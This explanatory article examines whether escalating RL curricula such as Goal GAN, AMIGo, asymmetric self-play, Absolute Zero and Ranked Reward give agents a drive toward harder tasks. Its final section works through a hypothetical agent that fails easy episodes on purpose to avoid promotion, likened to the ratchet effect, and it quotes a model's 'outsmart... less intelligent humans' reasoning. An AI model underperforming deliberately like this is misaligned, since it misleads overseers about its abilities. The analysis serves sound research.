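# Do Escalating Training Curricula Give the Trained Agent an Escalating Drive?

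## What is an escalating curriculum, and what does the agent trained in it optimize?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called the reward, and a learning rule adjusts the program so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. This works badly when a task is so hard that the untrained program never earns any reward, because the learning rule then has no rewarded actions to learn from. Designers therefore often start with easy tasks and move to harder ones. A sequence of training tasks is called a curriculum, and in an escalating curriculum the tasks get harder as the program succeeds.

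An agent trained on increasingly hard tasks may simply have become good at them, or it may also have acquired its own drive toward harder tasks, which would carry over into what it does after training. To tell which, we need to look at what each part of the training system does, because the part that raises the difficulty is usually separate from the agent.

### A robot that walks to points on the floor

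Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a simulated four-legged robot, "the ant", to reach any point it was given in a square ten metres across.

At each time step the robot is in a state *s* (the positions and speeds of its body and joints) and takes an action *a*, a command to its eight joints. The *policy* is the trained mapping from the robot's observations to its actions, here a small neural network. The word "agent" is best kept for the policy alone. An *episode* is one attempt, which for the ant lasts at most 500 time steps before the environment resets. A *goal* *g* is a target point, and the *goal space* is the set of all points that training can pick as targets. A policy that takes the goal as an extra input is *goal-conditioned*, written π(*a* | *s*, *g*), the probability of action *a* given state *s* and goal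 *g*. The same network can steer the robot to the door or to the window, depending on which one is *g*.

The reward is 1 when the ant's centre of mass comes within half a metre of the target and 0 at every other step, and the episode ends on arrival. The total reward for an episode is therefore either 1 or 0, and its expected value is a probability of success:

R^g(π) = P(the robot reaches *g* within *T* steps, given π and *g*)

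Reaching a point one metre away earns a reward of 1, and so does reaching the far corner. The reward formula has no term for difficulty, for the number of points already mastered, or for walking farther than the target. If anything, nearer points count for more, because the learning rule discounts reward by a factor of 0.998 per time step. At the start of the episode, success after 50 steps counts for about 0.90 and success after 400 steps for about 0.45. The policy can't respond by choosing a nearer goal, though, because the goal is fixed before it moves.

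Florensa and colleagues have a broader aim, coverage, which they define as the average probability of success over all goals in the space. Coverage rises when the ant learns to reach distant points. But it is an average over many episodes with different goals, and no single episode rewards the policy for having widened its range.

### The two loops

Drawing target points at random from the whole square would be the simplest way to train. Florensa and colleagues tried it and it did very poorly, because most attempts aimed at points that the ant could not yet reach, and these taught it nothing. Penalizing the ant for its distance from the target at every step did not rescue the method either: the robot settled into not moving. What worked was a second component that picks the goals, a *curriculum generator*. Training then repeats four steps:

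1. The generator draws a batch of goals from the goal space.
2. The policy attempts them, one episode per attempt.
3. A learning rule updates the policy to raise its reward on the goals it was attempting.
4. A separate learning rule updates the generator, using the policy's success rate on each goal, so that the next batch is of suitable difficulty.

Steps 2 and 3 make up the policy's loop, and steps 4 and 1 make up the generator's. The generator receives the policy's success rates and sends back goals. Its objective is never part of the policy's reward.

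In Goal GAN, a method from Florensa and colleagues, a goal has "suitable difficulty" if the policy's probability of reaching it is between 0.1 and 0.9. This excludes goals that the policy almost never reaches and goals that it has mastered. The method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is a pair of networks trained against each other. One learns to distinguish suitable goals from unsuitable ones, and the other learns to generate goals that the first classifies as suitable. A third of the training goals come from a store of earlier ones, so that the policy can still reach them as training continues.

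The exact thresholds hardly matter because the success rate for most goals is an average over at most four attempts. Any lower threshold below 0.25 and any upper threshold above 0.75 would sort those goals the same way. In practice, the rule keeps goals that the policy has both reached and missed in recent attempts.

Applied to the ant, this produced a growing ring of targets around the starting point. The ring moves outward because nearby points leave the band as the ant masters them, and points a little farther out enter it. The algorithm has no instruction to choose more distant goals. In a companion experiment with a simple point moving through a maze, coverage rose from 0.014 in the first round to 0.53 in the tenth and 0.98 in the hundredth, leaving almost no room for further escalation. The escalation comes from applying a fixed rule to an improving policy, within a goal space that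 the designers had bounded beforehand.

In the ant experiments, only about a fifth of the generated goals fell inside the band at any time, so a typical batch mixed goals the policy had half learned with ones it had mastered and ones far beyond its ability. The idea that each success leads to a harder task therefore describes the average over many batches better than the sequence of individual episodes.

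The method is still in use. *Self-Curriculum Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Shape Control of Deformable Linear Objects* (2026) applies a rule of intermediate difficulty to robots that bend flexible, cable-like objects into shape. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, lists as one benefit of such curricula that they keep pushing the agent to the limits of its capacity.

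### Who sets the goals of an "autotelic" agent?

Much of the literature describes the same systems as *autotelic* agents, from the Greek for "self" and "end", meaning that they set their own goals. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) proposed the term in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* for agents with an intrinsic motivation to represent, generate, pursue and master their own goals, and their survey lists Goal GAN among the examples. Read quickly, this description seems to show that the ant seeks harder goals, because it sets its own goals and those goals get harder.

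Calling an agent autotelic does not settle the question, because the word doesn't specify which component sets the goals. Colas and colleagues write that many existing systems count as autotelic if the definition of the agent includes the goal-sampling mechanism. Their example is Agent57, a game-playing algorithm that chooses, at the start of each training episode, how to weigh the game's score against a bonus for exploration. Its designers presented this selection technique as independent of the agent. Colas and colleagues count it as part of the agent, so Agent57 "becomes autotelic" without any change to the program.

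An observer is largely free to choose where to draw that boundary. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that many learning algorithms behave identically wherever it is drawn. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that even whether a system has a goal depends on the observer's frame of reference. Whether or not that stronger claim is right, the answer to "Does the agent set itself harder goals?" is yes if the boundary includes the generator and no if it doesn't, although the ant walks the same way in both cases. The question of what the policy does once the generator is gone has a firmer answer, and the policy is normally the part that people keep.

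In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026), the policy that looks for difficult goals and the policy that goes into use are different networks with different rewards, although the paper uses the term "self-imposed goals". The first policy searches a grid world for goals that are hard for the second. Another network predicts each candidate's difficulty, and a fixed rule samples from the candidates between 0.1 and 0.9. The second policy, the only component evaluated afterwards, has to achieve the sampled goal. It does not receive the goal as an input and must discover it from the reward. That reward is 1 − 0.9·(*t*/256) for success at step *t* of a 256-step episode, so a goal that takes longer earns a smaller reward.

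Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, make the same distinction in a general architecture. One module chooses goals and learns from an "intrinsic reward", typically the recent rate of improvement on a goal, while a separate module learns which movements achieve the goal. In one of their examples, a wheeled robot must push a ball by a given amount. In the simplest version, the reward is exp(−*d*²), where *d* is the distance between the push requested and the push achieved, so the module that acts is penalized for overshooting. A robot that moves the ball two units when the goal was one unit in the same direction receives about 0.37 instead of 1.

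The borrowed word carries some connotations of human goal-setting, which is organized differently. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses "autotely" for the human ability to formulate goals consciously from one's own system of values. A runner who decides on a longer race next year chooses it by the same values that later motivate her to train. Goal GAN instead uses separate networks with different criteria, one choosing goals with a success rate inside the band and the other acting to reach them. By a stricter standard, the field has hardly begun. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) calls building agents that can represent, generate, select and achieve their own goals a major open challenge. Colas and colleagues likewise found that most of the systems they surveyed draw their goals from a bounded space defined by engineers.

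### Skill, pay and preference

Three properties of the trained ant are easy to confuse. It may have *skill* at hard tasks, so that it reaches the far corner when told to. It may have received more *reward* for hard tasks, so that reaching the far corner was rewarded more than reaching a nearby spot. And it may have a *preference* for hard tasks, so that it would go to the far corner when a nearer target would do as well. Goal GAN is designed to produce the skill, and it gives no extra reward for difficulty. Whether a preference could still arise is an open empirical question, because a trained policy can behave as if it were pursuing something other than what its training rewarded (goal misgeneralization is the best-known case).

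Watching the ant walk to more named points cannot reveal such a preference, because its policy π(*a* | *s*, *g*) takes the goal as an input and cannot choose one. Abel and colleagues recall a classical result about inferring rewards from behaviour, which is that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything a system does. To learn what a policy favours, one has to intervene by putting it in situations where different learned goals would lead to different actions.

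An escalating drive is a disposition of the policy itself. It could take three forms, and each needs its own test situation because an agent can have one without the others. For example, an agent might always pick the harder of two tasks but still stop as soon as it had finished.

To test whether the ant seeks harder targets, the tester can let it choose between a near point and a far point, adding any output the ant needs to choose. Reaching either point earns 1 and ends the episode. Suppose the ant reaches near points 95% of the time and far points 60% of the time. A policy that maximizes expected reward would choose the near point, and each choice of the far point gives up 0.35 of expected reward, so consistently choosing the far point would be strong evidence that the ant seeks difficulty. If the tester instead picks two tasks with equal success rates, expected reward is the same for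 both, and the test can detect a weaker preference. But a weaker preference may arise only because the ant practised on distant points most recently. The natural control is a policy of equal skill trained on the same points in shuffled order.

**Expanding the goal space.** The tester lets the agent set its own next goal, with no reward attached to the choice, and checks whether the goals move outside the set used in training and keep moving outward after each success. A single extravagant goal is weak evidence of an escalating drive. Forestier and colleagues mention that their robot could sample the goal of moving the ball by (100, 100) because the goal space contains that point, even though the ball can travel only inside a 10-by-10 square. Better evidence would be a series of goals that climbs in a way random draws from the goal space would not.

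An agent **resists satiation** if it keeps pursuing a goal it has already met. To test for this, the tester starts the ant on its target, or lets the episode continue after the ant arrives, and watches whether it settles. The test needs a transient goal. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes transient goals, which an agent can set aside once it reaches the target, from invariant goals, which it must maintain continuously. A robot that keeps correcting its balance after it arrives is serving an invariant goal, so its activity doesn't show whether it resists satiation.

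The ant's training episodes end as soon as it comes within half a metre of the target *g*, so "walk to *g* and stop" and "walk toward *g* and keep going" earn the same reward. An ant may therefore keep walking past its target only because it has no training on what happens after it arrives. Continued effort starts to look like a drive when the agent loses something by continuing, and when an equally skilled agent from a curriculum that did not escalate stops in the same situation.

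## Which part of the system is rewarded when the goals get harder?

In Goal GAN, the escalation comes from a network separate from the policy. In other training systems, it may come from a fixed rule that filters the tasks, a teacher with a different objective, the same weights that solve the tasks, or a reward that compares the agent's results with its own past results.

If the acting policy earns more reward on harder tasks, the learning rule could directly reinforce seeking difficulty. Otherwise, a preference for difficulty could arise only as a side effect of training.

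### A rule that filters the tasks

Developers often teach language models to reason by having them write out solutions to problems, such as contest mathematics, whose final answers a program can check. *DAPO* (2025) describes an openly published system of this kind, built by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, which trains on about 17,000 problems. Each attempt is one episode. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, however hard the problem is, with a further deduction for answers that run too long.

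The learning rule samples 16 answers to a problem and compares them with one another. The *advantage* of an answer is the number that decides how strongly the rule reinforces or suppresses it:

A = (reward − mean reward of the 16 answers) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. As training went on, the model answered more and more problems correctly all 16 times, so it learned from fewer problems in each batch. *Dynamic sampling* discards problems whose answers are all right or all wrong and draws more until the batch is full. When the developers added it as the last of several changes, the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 42% to 50%.

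This filter produces an escalating curriculum without ranking the problems by difficulty. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 attempts fail with probability 0.99¹⁶, about 0.85, so the filter usually discards it. Once the model solves it 20% of the time, the probability of 16 failures drops to about 0.03, and the filter nearly always keeps it. At 99%, the filter again discards it about 85% of the time, because every answer is right. The problems in the batch therefore get harder as the model improves, up to the limit of the fixed pool. The filter has no trainable parameters and doesn't change the reward for each answer.

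The advantage formula gives more weight to rare successes. If a fraction *p* of the 16 answers is correct, each correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*). A single success on a hard problem gets 3.87, about 15 times the 0.26 that each of 15 successes gets on an easy one. But the 15 failures on the hard problem each get −0.26, and the advantages for any one problem always add up to zero. The model therefore can't increase its total by facing harder problems, and it has no action that would select them. The larger weight only makes the model learn faster from a solution it has found once.

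*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) deliberately changes this balance by increasing the advantage of correct answers on hard problems. The model still doesn't choose its problems, so the extra weight reinforces a way of solving them.

Dynamic sampling doesn't push toward the greatest possible difficulty either. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it concentrates training on a narrow range of moderately difficult problems and discards the hard ones at the edge of the model's ability. Its practical value is also uncertain. In experiments from *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, after which dynamic sampling held back further improvement. Even so, *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) includes it in its default training setup.

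*Learning-progress* samplers, like the goal-choosing module of Forestier and colleagues, favour the tasks on which the policy is improving fastest. Suppose success rose from 0.90 to 0.91 on one task and from 0.20 to 0.35 on a second, and stayed at zero on a third. The sampler would mostly pick the second. *Automated Curricula Through Setter-Solver Interactions* (Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) cites Baranes and Oudeyer (2013) for this approach and adds that it also favours tasks on which the policy is getting worse. The curriculum can therefore become easier for a while. The policy again gets only its ordinary reward for the current task.

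### A separate teacher

A sampler can also be a trained network, and then it needs a reward of its own. Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with AMIGO*, trained two networks together in a grid world of rooms, doors and keys. The teacher receives the starting layout and names a tile. The student has to change what is on that tile, for example by walking onto it or by opening a door there. It earns 1 for doing so, and the learning rule discounts this reward for every step taken. The teacher's reward depends on *t*⁺, the number of steps the student needed, and on a threshold *t*\*:

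r(teacher) = +α if *t*⁺ ≥ *t*\*, and −β if *t*⁺ < *t*\*

If the student never reaches the goal, *t*⁺ counts as zero, so the teacher loses β for an impossible goal just as it does for an easy one.

Suppose the threshold is 10 steps and the discount is 0.99 per step. A goal that takes the student 6 steps gives the student a reward of 0.94 and the teacher −β. A goal that takes 14 steps gives the student 0.87 and the teacher +α. The harder goal therefore raises the teacher's reward and slightly lowers the student's.

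Goals get harder even if the threshold *t*\* never changes. As the student speeds up, a goal that once took 12 steps takes 8, and the teacher has to find a harder one to keep earning α. Campero and colleagues saw this in early experiments with a fixed threshold, but the right value differed between environments. They therefore added a rule that raises *t*\* by 1 whenever the student reaches ten goals in a row that each take more than *t*\* steps. AMIGo has two sources of escalation, the trained teacher and this hand-written rule, and both are outside the student.

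The design does reward the student for continuing. When the student reaches a goal before the episode ends, the teacher immediately sets another, for another reward of 1. The student therefore earns the most by finishing each goal quickly. Harder goals earn no bonus, so a student free to pick its own goals would do best with a string of nearby tiles.

*Asymmetric self-play* uses two policies, conventionally named Alice and Bob. In the original version, from Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Alice sets a task by doing it. Alice acts for *t*_A steps and stops, and Bob must then either undo the result or, after a reset, reproduce it. If Bob takes *t*_B steps, the rewards are:

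R(Bob) = −γ·*t*_B

R(Alice) = γ·max(0, *t*_B − *t*_A)

The constant γ only sets the scale. With γ = 1, a task that takes Alice 5 steps and Bob 12 gives Alice a reward of 7 and Bob −12. When Bob fails, *t*_B is the number of steps left after Alice's turn. In a 30-step episode, a 5-step task that Bob fails earns Alice 25 − 5 = 20, while a 10-step one earns her only 20 − 10 = 10. Alice's best choice is the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do. Bob loses reward with every extra step, so he does worse as the tasks get longer.

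Sukhbaatar and colleagues analyse where this escalation ends in a simple case with finitely many states, predictable moves, and a world that either resets or is perfectly reversible. At that point, neither policy can improve while the other stays the same. If Alice were still earning something on a task, Bob would be taking longer over it than she had, and could improve by taking the quickest route. So Alice must earn zero, and Bob must know the quickest route between any two states.

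Their paper describes Alice and Bob as two "minds" of one agent, but the two have separate parameters, and only Bob carries out the task the designers care about. Alice's weights may encode a preference for hard tasks, but they aren't used when Bob performs that task.

OpenAI's robotic version, *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021), has a simpler reward scheme. Alice earns a reward if Bob fails, and Bob earns one if he succeeds. The goal is whatever arrangement of objects Alice has left behind, so Alice's policy has already reached it. Alice may set up to five goals in an episode.

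A teacher can produce an escalating curriculum without earning more for harder goals. In the setter-solver method of Racanière and colleagues, the *solver* receives a goal and gets a single reward at the end of the episode, 1 for success and 0 for failure. One of its tasks is to bring a given colour into the centre of its view in a furnished room. To see green, it might have to carry a yellow object over to a blue one and look between them. A second network, the *judge*, learns to predict how likely the solver is to reach a given goal. The *setter* generates the goals. It takes as input a requested success probability *f*, drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and part of its training loss is

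(J(*g*) − log-odds of *f*)²

where J(*g*) is the judge's estimate for the goal *g*, also in log-odds. For a requested probability of 0.5, the loss is 4.8 if the judge puts the goal at 0.9, and also 4.8 if it puts the goal at 0.1. Two further terms favour variety and goals that the solver has reached before. No term makes a harder goal better in itself. As in Goal GAN, the goals get harder only because the solver improves. Racanière and colleagues also tried a loss that steers the setter toward goals the designers want, because difficulty alone can lead training astray. A self-driving car would find flips challenging, they point out, but learning them would do it little good.

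Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, applied the idea of a teacher to language models that use software tools. One model attempts tasks and earns a reward between 0 and 1 for success. Another, the simulator, writes the tasks and earns

R(simulator) = exp(−β(*p̂* − 0.5)²)

where *p̂* is the agent's success rate on a batch. Guo and colleagues chose one half because, under simplifying assumptions, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a success rate of 0.5 and only 0.09 at 0.9. The simulator then trains on its own past tasks, with more weight on those that earned more. Batches more than 0.1 away from the target don't count at all. If β were 10, the reward would range only from 0.90 to 1 across the remaining batches, so the cut-off would do most of the selecting. The simulator thus has no incentive to make tasks as hard as possible. A batch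 that the agent fails nine times in ten is as useless to it as one that the agent passes nine times in ten.

Regret-based curricula also have a separate teacher, whose reward is the gap between the best possible return on a task and the return the policy gets.

### One model that both sets and solves the tasks

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave one language model both jobs, writing short programming puzzles and then solving them. The prompt sets which job the model does, and training updates the same weights for both. Each puzzle starts from a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. A Python interpreter checks that the puzzle works and that the answer is right.

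As solver, the model earns 1 for a correct answer. As proposer, it earns a reward that depends on *s*, the share of eight attempts in which the same model solves the puzzle:

r(propose) = 1 − *s* if *s* is strictly between 0 and 1, and 0 if *s* is 0 or 1

A puzzle solved in one attempt out of eight therefore earns the proposer 0.875, one solved in four earns 0.5, and one solved in seven earns 0.125. A puzzle the model always or never solves earns nothing.

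Zhao and colleagues describe this as rewarding moderate difficulty, although the largest single reward goes to the hardest puzzle that the model can solve at all. Aiming for that puzzle is risky because all eight attempts may fail, which earns the proposer nothing. If the true chance of solving a puzzle is *p*, its expected reward is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸. This peaks at about 0.65, when *p* ≈ 0.26. The expected reward is about 0.50 for a puzzle with an even chance of being solved and about 0.29 for one with a 5% chance. So the model does best by writing puzzles that it would fail about three times in four.

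Here the weights that solve the tasks do receive updates that favour harder tasks. The updates also keep favouring harder tasks as the model improves. Proposing a puzzle that the model solves in two out of eight attempts earns a reward of 0.75, but once the model solves it in six out of eight, proposing a similar puzzle earns only 0.25. As expected, measures of the complexity of the proposed programs rose during training.

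The reward for proposing puzzles is less informative about how the model behaves when solving them. The learning rule compares each reward only with others for the same role and type of puzzle, which makes six separate groups. A highly rewarded proposal makes similar proposals more likely but gives no direct credit to anything the model writes while solving. A preference for difficulty could therefore reach the solving role only through the weights the two roles share. Such transfer is possible in principle, since training on programming puzzles raised two versions of the model's scores on mathematics tests by 10.9 and 15.2 points. But those tests measured skill, which can transfer without any preference.

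Zhao and colleagues ran one comparison that nearly tests for spillover. They trained a version of the model that still proposed puzzles but learned only from solving them. It averaged 45.4 on coding and mathematics benchmarks, against 46.8 for the version trained in both roles, so the proposer's reward seems to add a little skill. Benchmark scores can't show a preference, and neither could the ant's walks to named points. But a tester could give these two models the same kind of choice as the ant, between an easy and a hard puzzle for the same reward.

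Even in the proposing role, hard puzzles are weak evidence of a drive. The instructions call for puzzles that demand deep reasoning and list difficulty among the evaluation criteria, so a model that simply followed them well would write hard puzzles.

The same caution applies to the paper's most alarming example. A version based on the Llama 3.1 model wrote in its reasoning that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and ask for more research into it. The sentence follows a plan for a convoluted function whose output would be extremely hard to deduce, so it appears to come from the proposing role, in which the model had been prompted to produce a hard test. The example is a reason to watch such systems, but it provides little evidence about how the model approaches a puzzle set by someone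 else.

In a side experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked the model to build new programs out of earlier ones, so that the puzzles would grow harder. The model often avoided adding difficulty by writing a program that simply returned the earlier program's result. This shortcut fits poorly with a strong, general preference for hard puzzles, though it doesn't rule out some preference for them.

### A standard that rises with the agent's own record

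The escalation can also sit in the acting policy's own reward. Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Ranked Reward*, trained a program to pack a set of boxes into the smallest possible bin. Each packing gets a score *r* between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the bin is as compact as it could be. The learning rule doesn't use this score directly. It compares the score with a threshold taken from the program's last 250 results, for example their 75th percentile, *r*₇₅:

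- The reward is +1 if *r* > *r*₇₅, or if *r* = 1.
- The reward is −1 if *r* < *r*₇₅.
- The reward is +1 or −1 at random if *r* = *r*₇₅ and *r* is below 1.

Suppose the threshold is 0.90, so a score of 0.92 earns +1. A few rounds later, the program has improved and the threshold has risen to 0.94, so the same score earns −1. When a score equals the threshold, Laterre and colleagues choose the reward at random, because a guaranteed +1 would let the program keep earning it without improving.

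This directly rewards the acting policy for doing better than before. It doesn't reward the policy for taking on harder problems, because a typical set of ten boxes is as hard to pack at the end of training as at the start. Laterre and colleagues point out that a low score may just mean that a particular set of boxes was difficult, and the threshold isn't adjusted for that. A policy that could choose its own boxes would therefore earn the most reward by choosing easy ones.

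The pressure also has a limit, since a perfect packing always earns +1. One always existed in these experiments because the boxes were cut from a square or a cube. A stricter standard did not always give better results. With ten boxes, the 75th percentile gave the best training results, ahead of the 50th and the 90th, but on larger problems the 50th did best.

Measuring the policy against a threshold can make it act within an episode in ways an observer might mistake for ambition. Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and the policy can pack in two ways. A cautious method always scores 0.89. A risky one scores 0.95 half the time and 0.60 the other half, for an average of 0.775. The cautious method has the better average score, but it earns −1 every time, while the risky method's rewards average zero, so the policy would learn the risky method. It would do so without any representation of its past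 scores, because the network's input describes only the boxes and where they could go.

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used a related reward to ask why people get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they want. Their simulated agents learn from

f = w₁·*r* + w₂·(*r* − Q) + w₃·(*r* − ρ)

Here *r* is the reward from the task itself, Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it took, and ρ is an *aspiration level*. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each term counts. The second term represents habituation and the third represents comparison.

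Habituation occurs in a one-step task where an action always yields *r* = 1, with w₁ = w₂ = 1, w₃ = 0, and Q starting at zero. The first success gives f = 1 + (1 − 0) = 2. The learning rule moves Q toward f, which lowers f for the next success, until both settle at 1 and the same success gives half of what it gave at first. The agent still ranks this action above one that yields 0.5, because that action's value settles at 0.5.

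Suppose the comparison term is the only one in the reward, and the aspiration level ρ is 0.8. An action that yields 0.5 then gives a reward of −0.3, so its estimated value falls below that of an untried action, which is still zero, and the agent tries something else. An action that yields 1 gives +0.2, and the agent can settle on it. The aspiration level keeps the agent exploring until it finds something good enough. It doesn't rise after each success, because the designers fix it in advance, after searching for the weights and aspiration level that bring in the most task reward.

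Agents with these extra terms learned faster than standard ones and collected more task reward, with large gains where rewards were rare or the environment kept changing. They were also less "happy", if happiness is the moment-to-moment value of f, which Dubey and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. When the aspiration level was too high, the agents performed worse. This is probably because when ρ exceeds every available reward, each action the agent tries looks worse than the ones it has tried less, so it keeps switching for longer.

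Dubey and colleagues connect their findings to the human cycle of never-ending wants. In their model, the agent's restlessness comes from a fixed standard that the environment can't satisfy. The agent responds by trying other actions, and the reward doesn't favor difficult ones.

| Where the escalation sits | What the learning rule updates, and on what signal | Does the acting policy earn more for a harder task? |
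|---|---|---|
| A filtering rule: dynamic sampling, learning-progress samplers | The policy, on success at the task it was given. The rule only selects tasks. | No |
| A separate teacher: AMIGo, asymmetric self-play, setter-solver, GenEnv | The policy, on success or speed. The teacher, on how difficult the policy finds the task. | No. Where time counts, it earns less for tasks that take longer. |
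| One model in both roles: Absolute Zero | One set of weights, on correct answers when solving and on the failure rate of solvable puzzles when proposing. | Yes when proposing, no when solving |
| A reward relative to a standard: Ranked Reward, habituation and comparison | The policy, on its result compared with its recent scores, its expectations or an aspiration level. | No. It earns more for a better result, and the same result can earn less over time. |

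## Could an agent gain by changing the difficulty of its own future tasks?

Within a single episode, then, the acting policy almost never earns more reward for a harder task. But its successes and failures affect which tasks the curriculum generator gives it later. A *cross-episode incentive* is a gain in later episodes that depends on what the agent does in the current one. Such an incentive could produce an escalating drive only if training updates the policy in response to it and it favours harder tasks over easier ones.

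### What the update leaves out

Write q_k(*g*) for the probability that the generator sets goal *g* in round *k* of training, and θ for the adjustable weights of the policy's network. The expected reward in that round is

J_k(θ) = Σ_g q_k(*g*) · R^g(π_θ)

which is the success rate on each goal, weighted by how often the goal comes up. The learning rule moves θ in the direction that raises J_k fastest. That direction is the gradient, written ∇:

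∇J_k(θ) = Σ_g q_k(*g*) · ∇R^g(π_θ)

The gradient applies only to R^g. The generator has already drawn its goals when the update happens, so the rule treats q_k as a constant.

The generator then uses the policy's results to work out q_{k+1}, so the next round's goals also depend on θ. An agent that counted the next round's reward would need an extra term in its update:

Σ_g ∇q_{k+1}(*g*) · R^g(π_θ)

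This term measures how changing the agent's present behaviour would shift the next round's goals, weighting each goal by the reward the agent can expect from it. Ordinary policy-gradient updates do not compute this term.

We can still ask which way the missing term would push. The probabilities in q_{k+1} add up to 1, so the generator can make hard goals more common only by making easier ones rarer. If doing better now moves a share δ of the next round's goals from easy to hard, the agent's expected reward in that round changes by

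δ · (R^hard − R^easy)

When every goal gives the same reward, the agent simply gets that reward less often from a harder goal, so this number is negative. An agent that took its next round into account would therefore have a reason to do worse now.

### A hundred episodes

Suppose training lasts 100 episodes, in blocks of ten, and the agent starts on easy goals. If it succeeds at least nine times in a block, it moves permanently to hard goals. It reaches easy goals 95% of the time and hard ones 40% of the time, and each success earns a reward of 1. Assume for now that these success rates don't improve.

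| What the agent does | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Tries every time, and moves up after the first block | 9.5 + 90 × 0.4 = 45.5 |
| Fails two episodes per block on purpose | 10 × 8 × 0.95 = 76 |
| Stops trying after eight successes in each block, but tries throughout in the last | about 81 |

An agent that tries every time has a 9% chance of missing promotion in any one easy block, which raises its total only to about 46. The agent doesn't need to look far ahead to gain from holding back. If it counts only the first two blocks, it earns 17.1 by failing twice in the first and trying throughout the second, compared with 13.5 by trying throughout both.

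An ordinary training update discourages the agent from failing on purpose, even though doing so would earn more reward over the whole run. Failing an easy goal on purpose loses 0.95 of expected reward in the current episode, and the update reflects only that loss.

The result depends on the reward for hard goals. If each hard success earned a reward of *x*, trying throughout would earn 9.5 + 36*x*, which exceeds 76 once *x* is above about 1.85. To beat the more careful strategy in the last row, *x* would have to be about 2. Most of the systems described so far give no extra reward for difficulty, but policies rewarded for proposing tasks are an exception.

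Learning could also reverse the result. If practice raised the agent's average success on hard goals above 0.74 over the remaining 90 episodes, trying would earn more even if hard and easy goals gave equal reward. But in an escalating curriculum, the same rule would move the agent up again once it reached nine hard goals in ten. A generator that keeps success rates near one half leaves a farsighted agent little future reward to gain by trying.

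Holding back would also take few deliberate failures in some real systems. Missing one attempt in four would keep a nearby target inside Goal GAN's band, and failing one in ten would stop AMIGo's threshold from rising. No one has reported either agent doing this. The derivation suggests this is because the failures would reduce reward immediately, while the benefit would come in later episodes that the update doesn't count.

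### The ratchet effect

Economists know this problem from Soviet planning. Bhaskar recounts in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that when a factory met or exceeded its target, planners raised the target for the following years, which reduced the manager's current incentive to work hard. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) modeled the factory's choice over many periods, as it weighed the reward for better performance today against more ambitious targets later. The resulting *ratchet effect* is that firms underproduce to avoid demanding schemes in the future.

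That definition comes from *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983), which models a planner that doesn't know whether a firm's productivity is high or low. In the model, a productive firm's profit rises with the probability the planner assigns to its being unproductive, so the firm has a reason to look less productive than it is. The planner can revise its scheme freely after seeing the first period's output, whereas Weitzman assumed a revision rule fixed in advance. A curriculum generator is closer to Weitzman's planner because its rule is part of the program.

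Ranked Reward, the box-packing method, is especially similar because its standard also rises with past results. Suppose a program could jump at once to its best possible score, and that this score was below 1. It would earn +1 for about 60 packings, until those scores filled the top quarter of the 250 on record. After that, the same score would tie with the threshold, and the reward would be random. A program that improved by a tiny amount every 60 packings would keep earning +1 for much longer, so a program that counted all its future rewards would do best to improve slowly.

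People whose targets depend on their past results do hold back. Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, studied the sales force of CCU, Chile's largest drinks company, where about half of a salesperson's pay depends on sales relative to a monthly goal. One division set its goals by a published formula:

goal = 0.25 × last month's sales + 0.15 × sales two months ago + 0.10 × sales three months ago + 0.50 × sales twelve months ago

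Because the weights add up to 1, selling one extra crate this month raises the coming year's goals by a total of one crate.

Elsewhere in the company, supervisors had set the goals, and some raised them after good months much more than others did. In August 2016 the salespeople under these supervisors all moved to the formula. Some then faced less ratcheting than before and others faced more, so Bojilov and colleagues could compare how their sales changed. Reducing ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by 19% on average. Bojilov and colleagues estimate that removing ratcheting completely would raise sales by 34–39%, but they call this an upper bound because no firm could credibly promise never to use past sales.

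They also found that daily sales were 18% lower when a salesperson was up to 10% over the monthly goal, and 27% lower beyond 120% of the goal. This is weaker evidence of ratcheting because the company's commission flattens out and stops rising at 125% of the goal, so some slowdown would make sense even if next month's goal were fixed.

The effect isn't universal. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, observed substantial ratchet effects in the laboratory, but competition in the labour market nearly eliminated them. Bojilov and colleagues cite research on agricultural contracts in which Allen and Lueck (1999) found no ratcheting.

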